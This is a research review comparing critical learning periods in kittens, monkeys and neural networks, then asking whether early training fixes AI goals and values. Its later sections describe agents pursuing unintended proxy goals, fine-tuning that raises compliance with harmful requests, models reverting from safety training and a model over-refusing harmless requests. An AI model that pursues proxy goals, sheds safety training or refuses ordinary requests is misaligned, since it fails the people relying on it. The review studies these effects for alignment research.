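Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, deliberately reduced the curvature. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization, briefly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. In models with 60 million weights, it cut forgetting after fine-tuning on computer code by 80%, even when models trained with and without it had learned the code equally well. In a one-billion-weight model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, applying the method only during an extra 50 billion tokens of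 training reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decrease in the rate also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse. Yano and colleagues found that never lowering the rate still helps in long runs. Their one-billion-weight model, pretrained this way on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.7 points higher after fine-tuning than the best model whose rate had fallen. Strong weight decay during pretraining also helps in shorter runs. Han and colleagues pretrained models with up to four billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, and a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual value, gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

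Overtraining meets only one of the three conditions for a critical period. More pretraining data led to worse results, so a shortage of good examples is not the cause. But the pretraining data contain no temporary deficit, and the experiments vary the length of pretraining rather than the timing of a deficit. Fine-tuning is also usually too short to show whether the harm would persist after ample further training.

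The main symptom of overtrained models, losing old abilities too easily, is also the opposite of what happens in older human learners, who keep their first language and struggle with a new one. The small language models that gradually became worse at learning Vietnamese are closer to the human pattern, but their decline came from very long training rather than from missing an early window.

### Why a late language does less harm than early blur

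Blurring images early in training left image classifiers permanently worse under a falling learning rate, but the text models learned a language introduced late at least as well as one introduced early. The learning rate probably explains part of this difference. Constantinescu and colleagues reset the optimizer and learning rate before training on the second language, as is standard in fine-tuning. Their schedule steadily lowers the learning rate, so without the reset, training on the second language would have begun with a rate near zero. They acknowledge that the reset may have added plasticity. In Pawlak's experiments, a similar reset removed most of the harm from blur.

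Plantinga's models also learned their second language at a high learning rate. The combined results therefore do not show whether a model would still learn a language introduced late if the learning rate were already low, as it was when blur did the most damage.

The second phase also provides much more information than it does in the image experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labels, while a GPT-2 model predicts about 600 million tokens in every epoch of its second language. In the matrix experiments, early features did lasting harm only when the later data were too scarce to rule them out. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest another reason their models differ from the early simulations. Large models may have enough spare capacity to learn a second language without being held back by the first.

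Languages also have a lot in common. Even Java has nested structures and words that depend on other words far away. After training on German, Plantinga's models reached 80% accuracy in French with 30% fewer French updates than models starting from scratch. Training on a first language may therefore be more like training on upside-down photographs than on blurred ones.

Training a model on German before English differs from training it on blurred images before sharp ones, because German is not a degraded version of English and learning it does not teach the model to ignore English grammar. A closer counterpart to blur would be muffled speech, or English text with the words of each sentence shuffled, followed by normal English. Placing a fixed-length period of such input at different points in training, with and without a learning rate restart, would test for a critical period much more directly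 than changing the order of two intact languages.

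## How far the comparison with biology holds

In language models, learning one language first did little harm to learning a second until researchers added a penalty for changing the old weights. Blurring images early in training did lasting harm to image classifiers without any such penalty. Because these networks have no hormones or ageing tissue, Achille and colleagues suggest that critical periods may arise from information processing rather than biochemistry. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* offers its equations as an explanation of critical periods in animals too. Both proposals depend on how closely the networks match the animals and on what ends a critical period in a living brain.

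### Sensitivity curves in kittens and monkeys

Achille and colleagues compared their sensitivity curve with one that Olson and Freeman published in 1980. Olson and Freeman had closed one eye in kittens of different ages for 10 to 12 days, then recorded which eye the cells in the visual cortex responded to. Mitchell and Maurer express the effect as

effect = (P − N) / (100 − N)

where P is the percentage of cells that respond mainly to the open eye and N is the percentage in normal kittens. If N is 40 and P is 85, the effect is 0.75. Sensitivity in kittens peaks at four to five weeks of age and then declines, much as the network's peaks around epoch 30 and then declines.

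The resemblance between the kitten and network results is weaker evidence than it looks. The kitten study had only 14 deprived animals for 11 different conditions, and Achille and colleagues fitted its curve with a formula with four adjustable constants. The kittens' ten-day deprivation window is about a third of their age at peak sensitivity, while the network's 40-epoch window is longer than the whole period before its peak. Researchers also usually record from an animal's cortex as soon as the closed eye reopens, whereas the network's error is measured at the end of training, after a long recovery.

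A cell's eye preference also indicates little about how well an animal sees. Gorzek and Trachtenberg point out that a cell dominated by one eye can still respond normally to depth, and that the loss of vision after a squint or blur in one eye does not correlate with the shift in eye preference. The kitten curve therefore shows when the cortex can change, but it does not measure how much vision the animal permanently loses.

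An experiment on 11 macaques is a better match, because it measured vision after a deficit of fixed length. Harwerth and colleagues closed one of each monkey's eyes for 18 months, starting at different ages. Mitchell and Maurer report that when closure began by five months of age, acuity in the two eyes later differed about a hundredfold. The difference was sixfold when closure began at six months, and very small when it began after one year.

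### One eye or both

The original blur experiments degraded a network's only input, which is more like covering both eyes than one. The data on cataracts were too sparse for a sensitivity curve, so Achille and colleagues compared the networks with kittens that had one eye closed. But closing one eye disrupts the cortex far more than closing both. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens, over 98% of the recorded cells did not respond to the closed eye when only one had been closed, while more than half still responded to both eyes when both had been closed.

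The networks with two inputs are therefore closer to the biology. When Hubel and Wiesel covered a kitten's eyes alternately, so that both never saw at the same time, nearly all cells came to respond to only one eye. Units in the split-image network divided between the two inputs in the same way after early training on mismatched halves.

Guillery's 1972 experiment tested competition between the eyes more directly by closing one eye and damaging a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye's pathway developed only where the damage had removed its competitor, just as the blocked pathway in the linear model learned only the feature missing from the other pathway. The linear-network paper describes this as the deprived eye learning visual information, but Guillery's title refers to cell growth in the geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. Both results involve competition,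 but Guillery's does not show that gradient descent or anything like it produced the competition in animals.

Competition also fails to explain some human data. Children born with cataracts in both eyes later need a signal 4.9 times as strong as normal to tell which way a field of dots is moving, compared with 1.5 times for children who had a cataract in one eye. Acuity, by contrast, is usually worse in the children who had a cataract in one eye. Mitchell and Maurer suggest that hearing may take over parts of the visual cortex when neither eye supplies a clear image. Nothing comparable could happen in a classifier with a single input.

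### Darkness, noise and pruning

Achille and colleagues liken the mild harm from training on noise to the effect of raising animals in the dark. Mower found in 1991 that darkness slows the whole course of the critical period in cats, so that the effect of closing one eye peaks later and remains possible for longer. Cynader and Mitchell had concluded in *Prolonged sensitivity to monocular deprivation in dark-reared cats* (1980) that the capacity for change depends on more than age.

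The dark-rearing experiments measured how darkness alters vulnerability to a second deficit, while the network experiment measured the harm from noise itself. A matching test would train networks on noise first, then blur the images for a fixed number of epochs starting at different points in training. If noise acts like darkness, sensitivity to blur should peak later than it does without the noise. The direct harm from darkness is a closer comparison to the network result. Kittens raised in the dark for four months can eventually reach normal acuity, but those kept in the dark for six to ten months end up with progressively worse acuity.

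Achille and colleagues also compare the rise and fall of Fisher information with changes in the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. In the macaque visual cortex, this number rises rapidly after birth and then falls as the brain removes some synapses, a process called pruning. But Fisher information can fall because a classifier grows more confident, without any loss of connections. Pruning also continues throughout life, long after closing an eye has stopped having much effect, so a falling synapse count does not mark the end of the critical period.

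### Vulnerability and normal development

Networks become less sensitive to blur as their accuracy levels off, and in the linear model a block no longer affects a feature that the network has fully learned. In human vision, however, an ability can remain vulnerable after it matures or stop being vulnerable before then. Acuity reaches adult levels at six or seven years, but a cataract that starts at any time in about the first ten years can reduce it. The ability to judge the direction of motion keeps improving until about age twelve, yet only deprivation that begins in roughly the first year damages it.

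Mitchell and Maurer conclude that the timing of normal development does not predict the timing of vulnerability. This counts against the idea that a critical period ends because the brain has finished learning a skill, under which acuity should be safe by age seven and motion perception at risk until age twelve. The learning account could still hold if motion perception depends on some foundation laid in the first year, but someone would have to identify that foundation and show when the brain completes it.

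Different properties of the same cell can also become fixed at different times. Daw and colleagues showed kittens movement in one direction through one eye, then switched both the eye and the direction. Most cortical cells ended up responding to the second eye but to the first direction.

### Brakes on plasticity

Both network papers cite a 2004 review by the neuroscientist Takao Hensch for the standard biological account, in which biochemical changes open and close the critical period. Its onset depends on inhibition, by which some neurons reduce the activity of others, mostly through a chemical called GABA. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes how benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen GABA's effect, can make the period start earlier in animals. Deleting a gene needed to make GABA can delay it permanently. Mice with such a deletion show no shift in eye preference when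 one eye is closed, but *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that benzodiazepines restore the shift.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg dispute that inhibition opens the critical period. They argue that the cortex learns continuously, starting before the eyes open, and that inhibition later consolidates this learning. Recordings show the same balance of excitation and inhibition at eye opening as during the classic critical period. The drug treatments that seem to open the critical period early also disrupt the development of cells that combine input from both eyes.

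*Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several molecular brakes that close the critical period, including perineuronal nets (a mesh of proteins and sugars around certain neurons) and signals from myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres). Another is Lynx1, a protein that dampens the response to a chemical messenger involved in attention.

These brakes on plasticity take hold gradually. In *Age-Dependent Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Mice*, closing one eye for four days shifted eye preference in 25-day-old mice. In 95-day-old mice the shift took seven days of closure, and in 130-day-old mice even two weeks had no significant effect. Similarly, a network needs longer exposure to change when its learning rate falls, but the experimenter chooses that rate in advance.

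### Reopening a closed period

Researchers can remove some of these brakes in adults. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* describes restoring plasticity in the visual cortex by dissolving the material around neurons with an enzyme or by giving a drug that alters which genes are active. Mice without the receptor for Nogo, a myelin protein that limits the growth of nerve fibres, keep this plasticity into adulthood.

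Keeping an animal in darkness is a simpler way to reopen the critical period, and it allows new damage as well as repair. Mitchell and Maurer report that ten days in the dark made adult rats vulnerable again to three days of eye closure, and also improved vision in eyes that had been closed since infancy.

In kittens, the effect of darkness depended on its timing. Each kitten had one eye closed for a week at the age of one month. Some then went straight into darkness for ten days. They came out apparently blind in both eyes, which then improved together and reached normal acuity after about seven weeks. Other kittens first spent eight weeks with both eyes open, by which time acuity in the deprived eye had stopped improving. After ten days of darkness, that eye recovered fully in about a week, with no harm to the other. The treatment stopped working abruptly at around 190 days of age.

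Blocking all signals from the eyes can also help. *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (Fong, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) addresses why vision in a weak eye sometimes improves when the good eye is lost. The good eye may have been suppressing connections that already worked, or the loss of its signals may allow weak connections to strengthen. Only the second would be relearning in the sense that matters for networks. In the first case, the damage was less severe than it seemed.

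Adults' vision can still improve somewhat without drugs. Seven adults who had been treated for cataracts in both eyes as children played an action video game for 40 hours over four weeks. Most improved in acuity, contrast sensitivity and motion perception, and the gains were still present nine months later, but none of these abilities became normal. According to Mitchell and Maurer, drugs chosen because they affect the brakes on plasticity in mice had not improved the treatment of amblyopia in people by 2022. *Durable recovery from amblyopia with donepezil* reports a more encouraging result with one such drug.

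### Cause or consequence

Achille and colleagues suggest that the brain's loss of physical plasticity may be a result of learning rather than the reason learning slows. On this view, the brain first settles how to distribute information among its connections, then prunes those it no longer needs. They also propose an evolutionary version, in which the mechanisms that reduce plasticity evolved in response to limits that all learning systems face. Those mechanisms could still close the critical period in every individual animal, so only the claim about individual development conflicts with the standard account.

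The experiments on brakes count against that claim in its strongest form. Mice without the Nogo receptor can see and learn, yet their visual cortex stays plastic, so learning alone is not enough to end this kind of plasticity. The timing of the critical period can also change without any change in what an animal sees. *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress* reports that in mice without the gene *Mecp2*, the period comes about ten days early.

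Learning could still trigger the brakes on plasticity. Raising animals in darkness delays the end of the critical period, as this idea predicts, but darkness removes light and visually driven activity as well as anything to learn from. Closing both eyelids, which lets in some light but no clear shapes, does not change the timing. This suggests that light matters more than detailed vision, although an animal might learn something from dim, blurred light, as the networks did from blurred photographs.

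*Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* (Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a way that light could affect plasticity without learning. In mice, light around the time of eye opening raises blood levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. The hormone activates a receptor in astrocytes, which are support cells in the brain, and switches on genes that help them mature. This signalling restricts plasticity and may help end the critical period. The hormone's level can reflect the animal's exposure to light, but not what its visual cortex has learned.

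To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary learning and the brakes on plasticity independently. Two groups of animals could grow up with the same amount of light and visual activity, one seeing natural scenes and the other random patterns. Closing one eye for a fixed time at different ages would show whether the critical period ends earlier in animals that had more to learn. If it ends at the same age in both groups, light or maturation probably sets the timing.

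Researchers could test what makes the damage last by removing the brakes on plasticity in half of the animals with an early deficit, then giving all of them normal vision for a long time. Full recovery in the animals without brakes would mean that the brakes had preserved the damage. If those animals stayed impaired even though their cortex could change, the more likely cause would be a solution learned early that later experience does not replace, as in the networks.

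Experiments that reopen critical periods show that the brakes on plasticity limit later change. They cannot show what first applied the brakes, or whether every effect of early experience would disappear without them. In networks, both reduced plasticity and early experience itself could contribute to lasting harm. Early blur did lasting harm at a small constant learning rate, even though no schedule reduced plasticity, but Pawlak removed most of the harm by resetting the learning rate to a high value.

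### A model from computational neuroscience

In the 2024 conference paper *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe contrast two similar explanations for critical periods. A genetic switch might change the learning rule at a set time, or an early deficit might lead the same learning rule to a different solution. They think the second explanation fits sleeper effects better, in which damage appears long after the deficit. For example, a cataract in one eye can prevent normal depth perception even if surgeons remove it within the first two months of life, before depth perception normally emerges.

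Their model consists of a fixed "teacher" network that labels random inputs and a "student" network that learns to match the labels. Early in training, the student learns from an altered teacher with the weights

W_early = γW + √(1 − γ²) Z

where W are the true teacher's weights and Z is random. At γ = 0.95, the altered weights are 0.95 times the true ones plus about 0.31 times the random ones. Students spent one million steps with the altered teacher and four million with the true one. Even at γ = 0.95, their error levelled off well above that of a student trained only on the true teacher for four million steps.

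The researchers attribute this to a slowdown that occurs when the student's units have only partly specialized, so longer training might still close the gap. In another version, they froze some units early in training. Units frozen for long enough never became active afterwards, unless the labels were noisy enough. The results are preliminary. Because the deficit always came first, they also do not show that the same deficit would be harmless later.

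### Epochs, ages and experience

An epoch has no fixed equivalent in an animal's life, because how much a network learns in an epoch depends on the learning rate. Animals also change with age in ways that don't depend on learning, such as the maturation of inhibition. Rescaling one time axis to align the two peaks therefore doesn't show whether the same process produced both.

The data differ even more between networks and animals. A CIFAR-10 network sees the same labelled photographs repeatedly, and once it has memorized them, further training does little to replace the features it learned from blurred images. A kitten whose eye has been reopened sees a continuous stream of new, unlabelled images and chooses where to look. A shortage of later data can explain the lasting harm in the linear models, but it can hardly explain why a kitten stays impaired for years.

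## Whether early training fixes goals and values

An early deficit can do lasting damage to a kitten's vision or an image classifier's accuracy. Whether early training also fixes a system's goals is a separate question. A goal here means what a system's behaviour consistently works towards across situations, as distinct from what the system can perceive or do. The blur, label and warm-start experiments measured how well a network performed a task that researchers had chosen for it, and did not measure goals.

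### Seeing the coin and seeking the coin

Suppose developers train an agent to run through the levels of a game and reward it for picking up a coin, which lies beside the exit in every training level. The agent can earn the full reward by heading for either the coin or the exit, so its training score doesn't show which one it is pursuing. Developers can find out by moving the coin. If the agent runs straight past the coin to the exit, its internal activity may still register the coin as clearly as before. In that case, the agent represents both objects but pursues only the exit.

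This is called goal misgeneralisation: in unfamiliar situations, the agent remains competent but works towards an unintended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal condition for when training cannot tell two goals apart. A training environment is ambiguous between the objectives U and U′ if, for every training distribution σ,

optimal policies for U in σ = optimal policies for U′ in σ

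The coin levels meet this condition. They would not if the coin were elsewhere in even one level in a hundred, because an agent that ignored the coin would then lose a little reward, though the pressure to seek coins would still be weak.

Damage to perception and a misplaced goal can occur separately. An agent trained early on blurred images might mistake rocks for coins and still chase everything that looks like a coin, while an agent with perfect vision might ignore coins. Perception limits which goals an agent can pursue, since an agent that can't tell coins from rocks can't reliably seek only coins. Early blur could therefore rule out some goals, but it would not determine which of the others the agent pursues.

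Goals might be easier to change than perception. Networks trained on permuted labels recovered fully because they already had useful features and could correct their answers mostly in the last layer. If an agent represents both coins and exits, further training might likewise switch its goal from one to the other through small changes near its output. This is only an analogy, and a goal could equally depend on weights throughout the network.

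### What the known mechanisms would predict for goals

The mechanisms behind lasting harm to perception suggest several predictions about goals. These are inferences, because the original experiments did not measure goals.

In the two-pathway linear network, when one pathway learned a feature, it removed the error that the other pathway needed to learn the same feature. A proxy goal learned first could likewise remove the error an agent needs to learn the intended goal. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which lies beside the exit in 95% of levels and somewhere else in the other 5%, and it learns to reach exits first because they are easier to find. It then earns the full reward in 95% of levels, so it can learn that coins matter only from the other 5%. An agent that learned about coins first would earn the full reward in every level and would not need to seek exits.

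In the matrix completion experiments, unwanted early features survived only when the later data were too scarce to rule them out. By analogy, exit-seeking should survive any amount of further training on levels where the coin is beside the exit, but give way after enough training on levels that separate the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supports the prediction that such levels help. Its method reduces goal misgeneralisation by choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, which favours levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. The result does not show whether it matters when the agent sees these levels.

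In reinforcement learning, an early goal can also persist because the agent's behavior affects the data it collects, whereas an image classifier trains on the same photographs whatever it has learned. An agent that always runs straight to the exit rarely touches a coin that lies elsewhere, so it rarely receives the reward that would correct its goal. This would add to the primacy bias.

Small learning rates should also help an early goal last, as they did with features learned from blurred images. Developers usually raise the rate again for fine-tuning, so this effect may matter more within pretraining than in the move from pretraining to later stages.

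### How much the order of training could matter

Path dependence means that a trained network depends on the order of its training, as well as on the data and objective it ends with. If goals are strongly path-dependent, two developers who use the same data in different orders could end up with systems that have different goals. A test of a system's goals halfway through training would also be good evidence about the finished system. If path dependence is weak, later training could change goals that looked reassuring at the midpoint, but developers could predict the final goals from the data and objective without tracing every stage.

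The case for strong path dependence rests on the competition just described and on the possibility of several stable solutions. If coin-seeking and exit-seeking each work well enough, training puts little pressure on a network that has learned one to switch to the other. Some mechanisms may also help only once all their parts are in place, which would make them hard to reach from a different solution.

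However, networks can reorganize late in training, as they do in grokking. Solutions that look very different may also be connected by paths along which the loss stays low, especially in networks with many weights.

Whether early training fixes a network's goals and values probably depends on the training procedure. Das and colleagues found this kind of dependence for the size of a network's initial weights, which mattered a great deal under one training recipe and not at all under another.

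Persistence alone is not evidence of path dependence. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a simple learner that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The learner counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice and acts in proportion to the counts.

Suppose the learner starts with a count of one for each choice and then receives 98 rewards for following the rule. It now breaks the rule with a probability of 1/100. If it moves to an environment that rewards only the task, ten rewards raise this probability to 11/110, or 10%, and 98 rewards raise it to one half. With 980 initial rewards for following the rule, the probability would reach one half only after 980 task rewards. This matches the paper's general result that more experience makes conduct harder to reverse, although violations begin long before the probability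 reaches one half.

A learner that only counts its experiences ends up the same whatever order they come in. Its good conduct lasts because it had a lot of training in it, not because that training came first. Brennan and colleagues also consider learners with limited memory, whose conduct is easier to undo because they forget old experience. Neither kind of learner has a critical period, so researchers have to rule out the effects of both quantity and recency before they can attribute lasting conduct to early training.

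### Agents that learn one goal after another

An experiment with simple game agents comes closest to directly testing whether the order of goals matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, with three million steps per goal. They then placed every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

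The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to give each object a single score. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Features of the first goal kept their attraction after the second stage, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, its attraction increased, and the second goal's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. This would be expected if the features competed for the remaining error.

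Brown and Young describe the process with a model in which an object's value depends on the values of its features, and training on a goal raises those values until the goal object reaches a target. In a simplified version, all features learn equally fast, start at zero and do not affect each other, and the target is 1. Training on a black cross then gives black and cross 0.5 each. A red cross is now already worth 0.5 because of its shape, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. Reversing the order gives a different result:

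| Order of goals | Black | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

An agent with the values in the top row would tend to choose a black ring over a red one, and an agent with the values in the bottom row would tend to choose the red one. If the goals shared no feature, their order would make no difference in this simplified version.

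To see how much order matters in practice, Brown and Young compared versions of the full model that used different amounts of information about an agent's training. Lower numbers mean better predictions of the agents' choices:

| Information used | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All stages in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
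| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| None (random guess) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the earlier goal made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the goals made them only slightly worse. The first column may understate the effect of order because it includes agents with only one goal, which have no order to ignore. The loss from ignoring order is larger in the second column, at about a fifth of the loss from ignoring the first stage. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not fully capture how order works.

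The early goals in this experiment survived a second stage of training, but that stage was only as long as the first, and the experiment used only one random seed per agent. Much longer training on the second goal might have erased what remained of the first.

### Safety data from the start or later

Developers of language models face a similar question in deciding when to introduce data meant to make a model safe. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text judged safe. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the risks, examples of refusals and, in some runs, a tag that marked harmful material.

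The best time to introduce the safety data depended on the test. When the models generated text in the usual way, those that began receiving the data after 20% or 60% of training were generally the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at around 20% worked best. But when the tags were used during generation to discard text that was likely to turn harmful, introducing the data from the beginning of training usually gave the safest results.

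Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless text using the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked better the earlier the safety data had been introduced, especially in models trained with the tags. The models that represented harm most clearly were therefore not the ones that behaved most safely in ordinary use.

An earlier start also meant more safety data. If the data arrived at a steady rate, a model that received them from the beginning saw two and a half times as much as one that started 60% of the way through pretraining. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. But in every run the safety data continued until the end of pretraining, so the study cannot show what early exposure would do if it stopped.

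### A persona from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied the timing of value-related training data while keeping the amount the same. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set. In each reflection, a fictional assistant commented on the document in light of a constitution, a written list of principles the assistant should follow. They trained one model with three billion weights on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another on the same reflections only in the final stage. They then trained both on the same 300,000 conversations.

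The model with reflections throughout did 14 percentage points better than the model with late reflections on hard questions about applying the constitution. In moral dilemmas unlike those in its training, it chose the risky option 19 points less often. It gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the model with late reflections and models without any favoured learning and creativity. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage of starting early was smaller, about 7 points on the hard questions and 4 on the dilemmas.

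Some of this advantage survived later training. Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, but those that had received reflections from the start stayed ahead. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of the loss in every model. But late reflections protected refusal of harmful requests at least as well as early ones did. Chemistry training without the safety examples raised compliance with direct harmful requests from about 2% to 20–60%, depending on the model.

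Minder and colleagues conclude that developers need to shape a model's values from the beginning. However, the model that started receiving reflections early kept receiving them until the end, so the experiment compares reflections spread across pretraining with reflections concentrated in its last stage. The early-start model's advantage may come from the wider range of contexts in which the reflections appeared. The learning rate also falls in the last stage, so the late reflections changed the model in smaller steps, as did the sharp images that arrived late in the blur experiments. Training a model with reflections only in the first tenth of pretraining would help to separate these explanations.

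The later conversations also affected whether the early values showed in the model's behaviour. Its particular advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the conversations used the same persona as the reflections. But pretraining also had its own influence. When the researchers removed every conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, the model whose pretraining had covered the article still cited it 21% as often as before, on average, while a model without reflections never cited it.

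The evidence that these are goals is limited. The researchers measured values by comparing the probabilities a model gave to fixed answers. A model that picks the honest option in a multiple-choice dilemma might not act honestly when a long task gives it an incentive to deceive.

### What later training erodes

The survival of a value also depends on the kind of training that follows. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started from a Llama model with eight billion weights that had trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They gave copies of it further training either on coding or on general helpfulness. In some runs the models imitated example answers, and in others they learned from rewards. These are their scores on questions about the treatment of animals:

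| Further training | Imitating examples | Learning from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |

Imitating coding examples left compassion intact, since the five-point rise was within the margin of error, but imitating helpfulness examples removed much of it. Learning from rewards reduced compassion in both coding and helpfulness training, although it used 1,500 prompts, compared with 5,000 examples for imitation.

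Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes more because it uses the same parts of the model as moral judgement. They did not measure this overlap, and the helpfulness examples may have been poor. The model trained on them dropped from 56% to 22% on the benchmark's control questions, which suggests a broader decline. The reward experiments used different reward models for coding and helpfulness, so the subject of the training was not the only difference. A second benchmark, on general moral reasoning, gives little support either way. In English, the coding-trained model led by 25.5 points in one run and by only 2.8 in another.

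The compassion documents came after ordinary pretraining, so this experiment does not test values learned early. But it shows that a value can survive thousands of training examples on one subject and erode quickly under training on another, which a test using only coding would not have shown.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (*Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2026) found a timing effect that favours late data. They took a one-billion-weight model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained copies on another 500 million tokens from different sources. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They then used the same examples to train all the copies to refuse harmful requests, and the copies' refusal rates were close at that point.

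The next stage trained the models on people's or AI systems' preferences between answers, without aiming at safety. In the main comparison, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 in the copy with safety text. A similar difference appeared when the researchers instead rewarded the models for solving arithmetic problems. Testing the models before this last stage would not have revealed the difference.

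Lu and colleagues then gave two copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, the copy that saw the safety text last lost about 21 points of refusal, compared with about 36 for the copy that saw it first. Another 500 million tokens of web text was enough to remove the protection, which is the opposite of what a critical period would produce.

The protection was also narrow, with no stable difference between the copies on tests of broader values or of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general habit of refusing rather than better judgement about harm. The effect shrank as the amount of earlier training grew, from 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others to 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after four trillion.

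### Returning to earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning can undo safety training with surprisingly little data. This could mean that later training easily overwrites values, or that values from pretraining persist through safety training and come back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

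In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples performed best before the second stage but declined fastest during it. The decline later slowed, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the learning rate has often fallen further in models with more pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues linked a falling rate to greater forgetting after fine-tuning.

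Another experiment compared moving a model forwards and backwards along its fine-tuning path. The researchers saved copies at successive points, collected answers from each, and trained each copy on the answers of another. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. In one comparison, using a seven-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards. But the earlier copies' answers may have been more predictable, which would lower the loss even if going backwards were no easier.

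Their theory explains the pull towards pretraining by the amount of data. It treats a model as a compressed version of all its training sets together. When a small new dataset is added, how well the model fits each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

change in fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / size of dataset i

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety data would change 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. This formula doesn't depend on which dataset came first. Pretraining is both the earliest stage and by far the largest, so we can't tell from a return to pretrained behaviour whether the order or the amount of data matters. Constantinescu and colleagues trained language models on one language and then another, with equal amounts of data in both phases, and found that learning a language first did not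 give it lasting protection against being forgotten.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies this account to individual training examples, arguing that those with large gradients, where the new answer differs most from what the model would have said, pull the model furthest from its safety training. If so, two fine-tuning sets of the same size could weaken safety training by very different amounts.

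*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that training a model back to its earlier behaviour does not fully undo the fine-tuning. In one experiment, a model was trained on positive film reviews, then in the opposite direction until its behaviour scored the same as before. It still gave the positive reviews a higher probability than the original model did. The difference was 0.107 nats per token after 128 steps of positive training and 0.126 after 1,024, or about 11% and 13% more probability for each token. Models with more positive training also returned to positive behaviour faster when that training resumed. A pull towards pretraining alone would not leave such a trace. The result resembles the faster relearning of a forgotten language, but a trace in a model's probabilities is very different from a goal that still directs its behaviour.

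On balance, these experiments support the idea that early training has a lasting influence more than the idea that it fixes goals. Earlier training can leave traces, bias later choices and change how easily new behaviour is lost. But moderate amounts of later training often changed the behaviour itself, and none of the experiments found an early goal that survived long training against it at a high learning rate.

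### An experiment that could settle the question

The maze and coin tasks are cheap enough for a direct test. Most of the training would reward the agent for reaching a coin, in levels where the coin and the exit lie apart. During a window of k steps, the same kinds of level would reward the exit instead. Different runs would place this window at different points but contain the same levels in the same amounts. A long final phase, identical in every run, would follow. The effect of a window that starts at step t would be

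G_k(t) = P(t, t + k) − P₀

where P(t, t + k) is the share of unfamiliar levels in which the finished agent heads for the exit instead of the coin, and P₀ is the same share for an agent that never had the window. This is the sensitivity measure from the blur experiments, applied to goals instead of errors.

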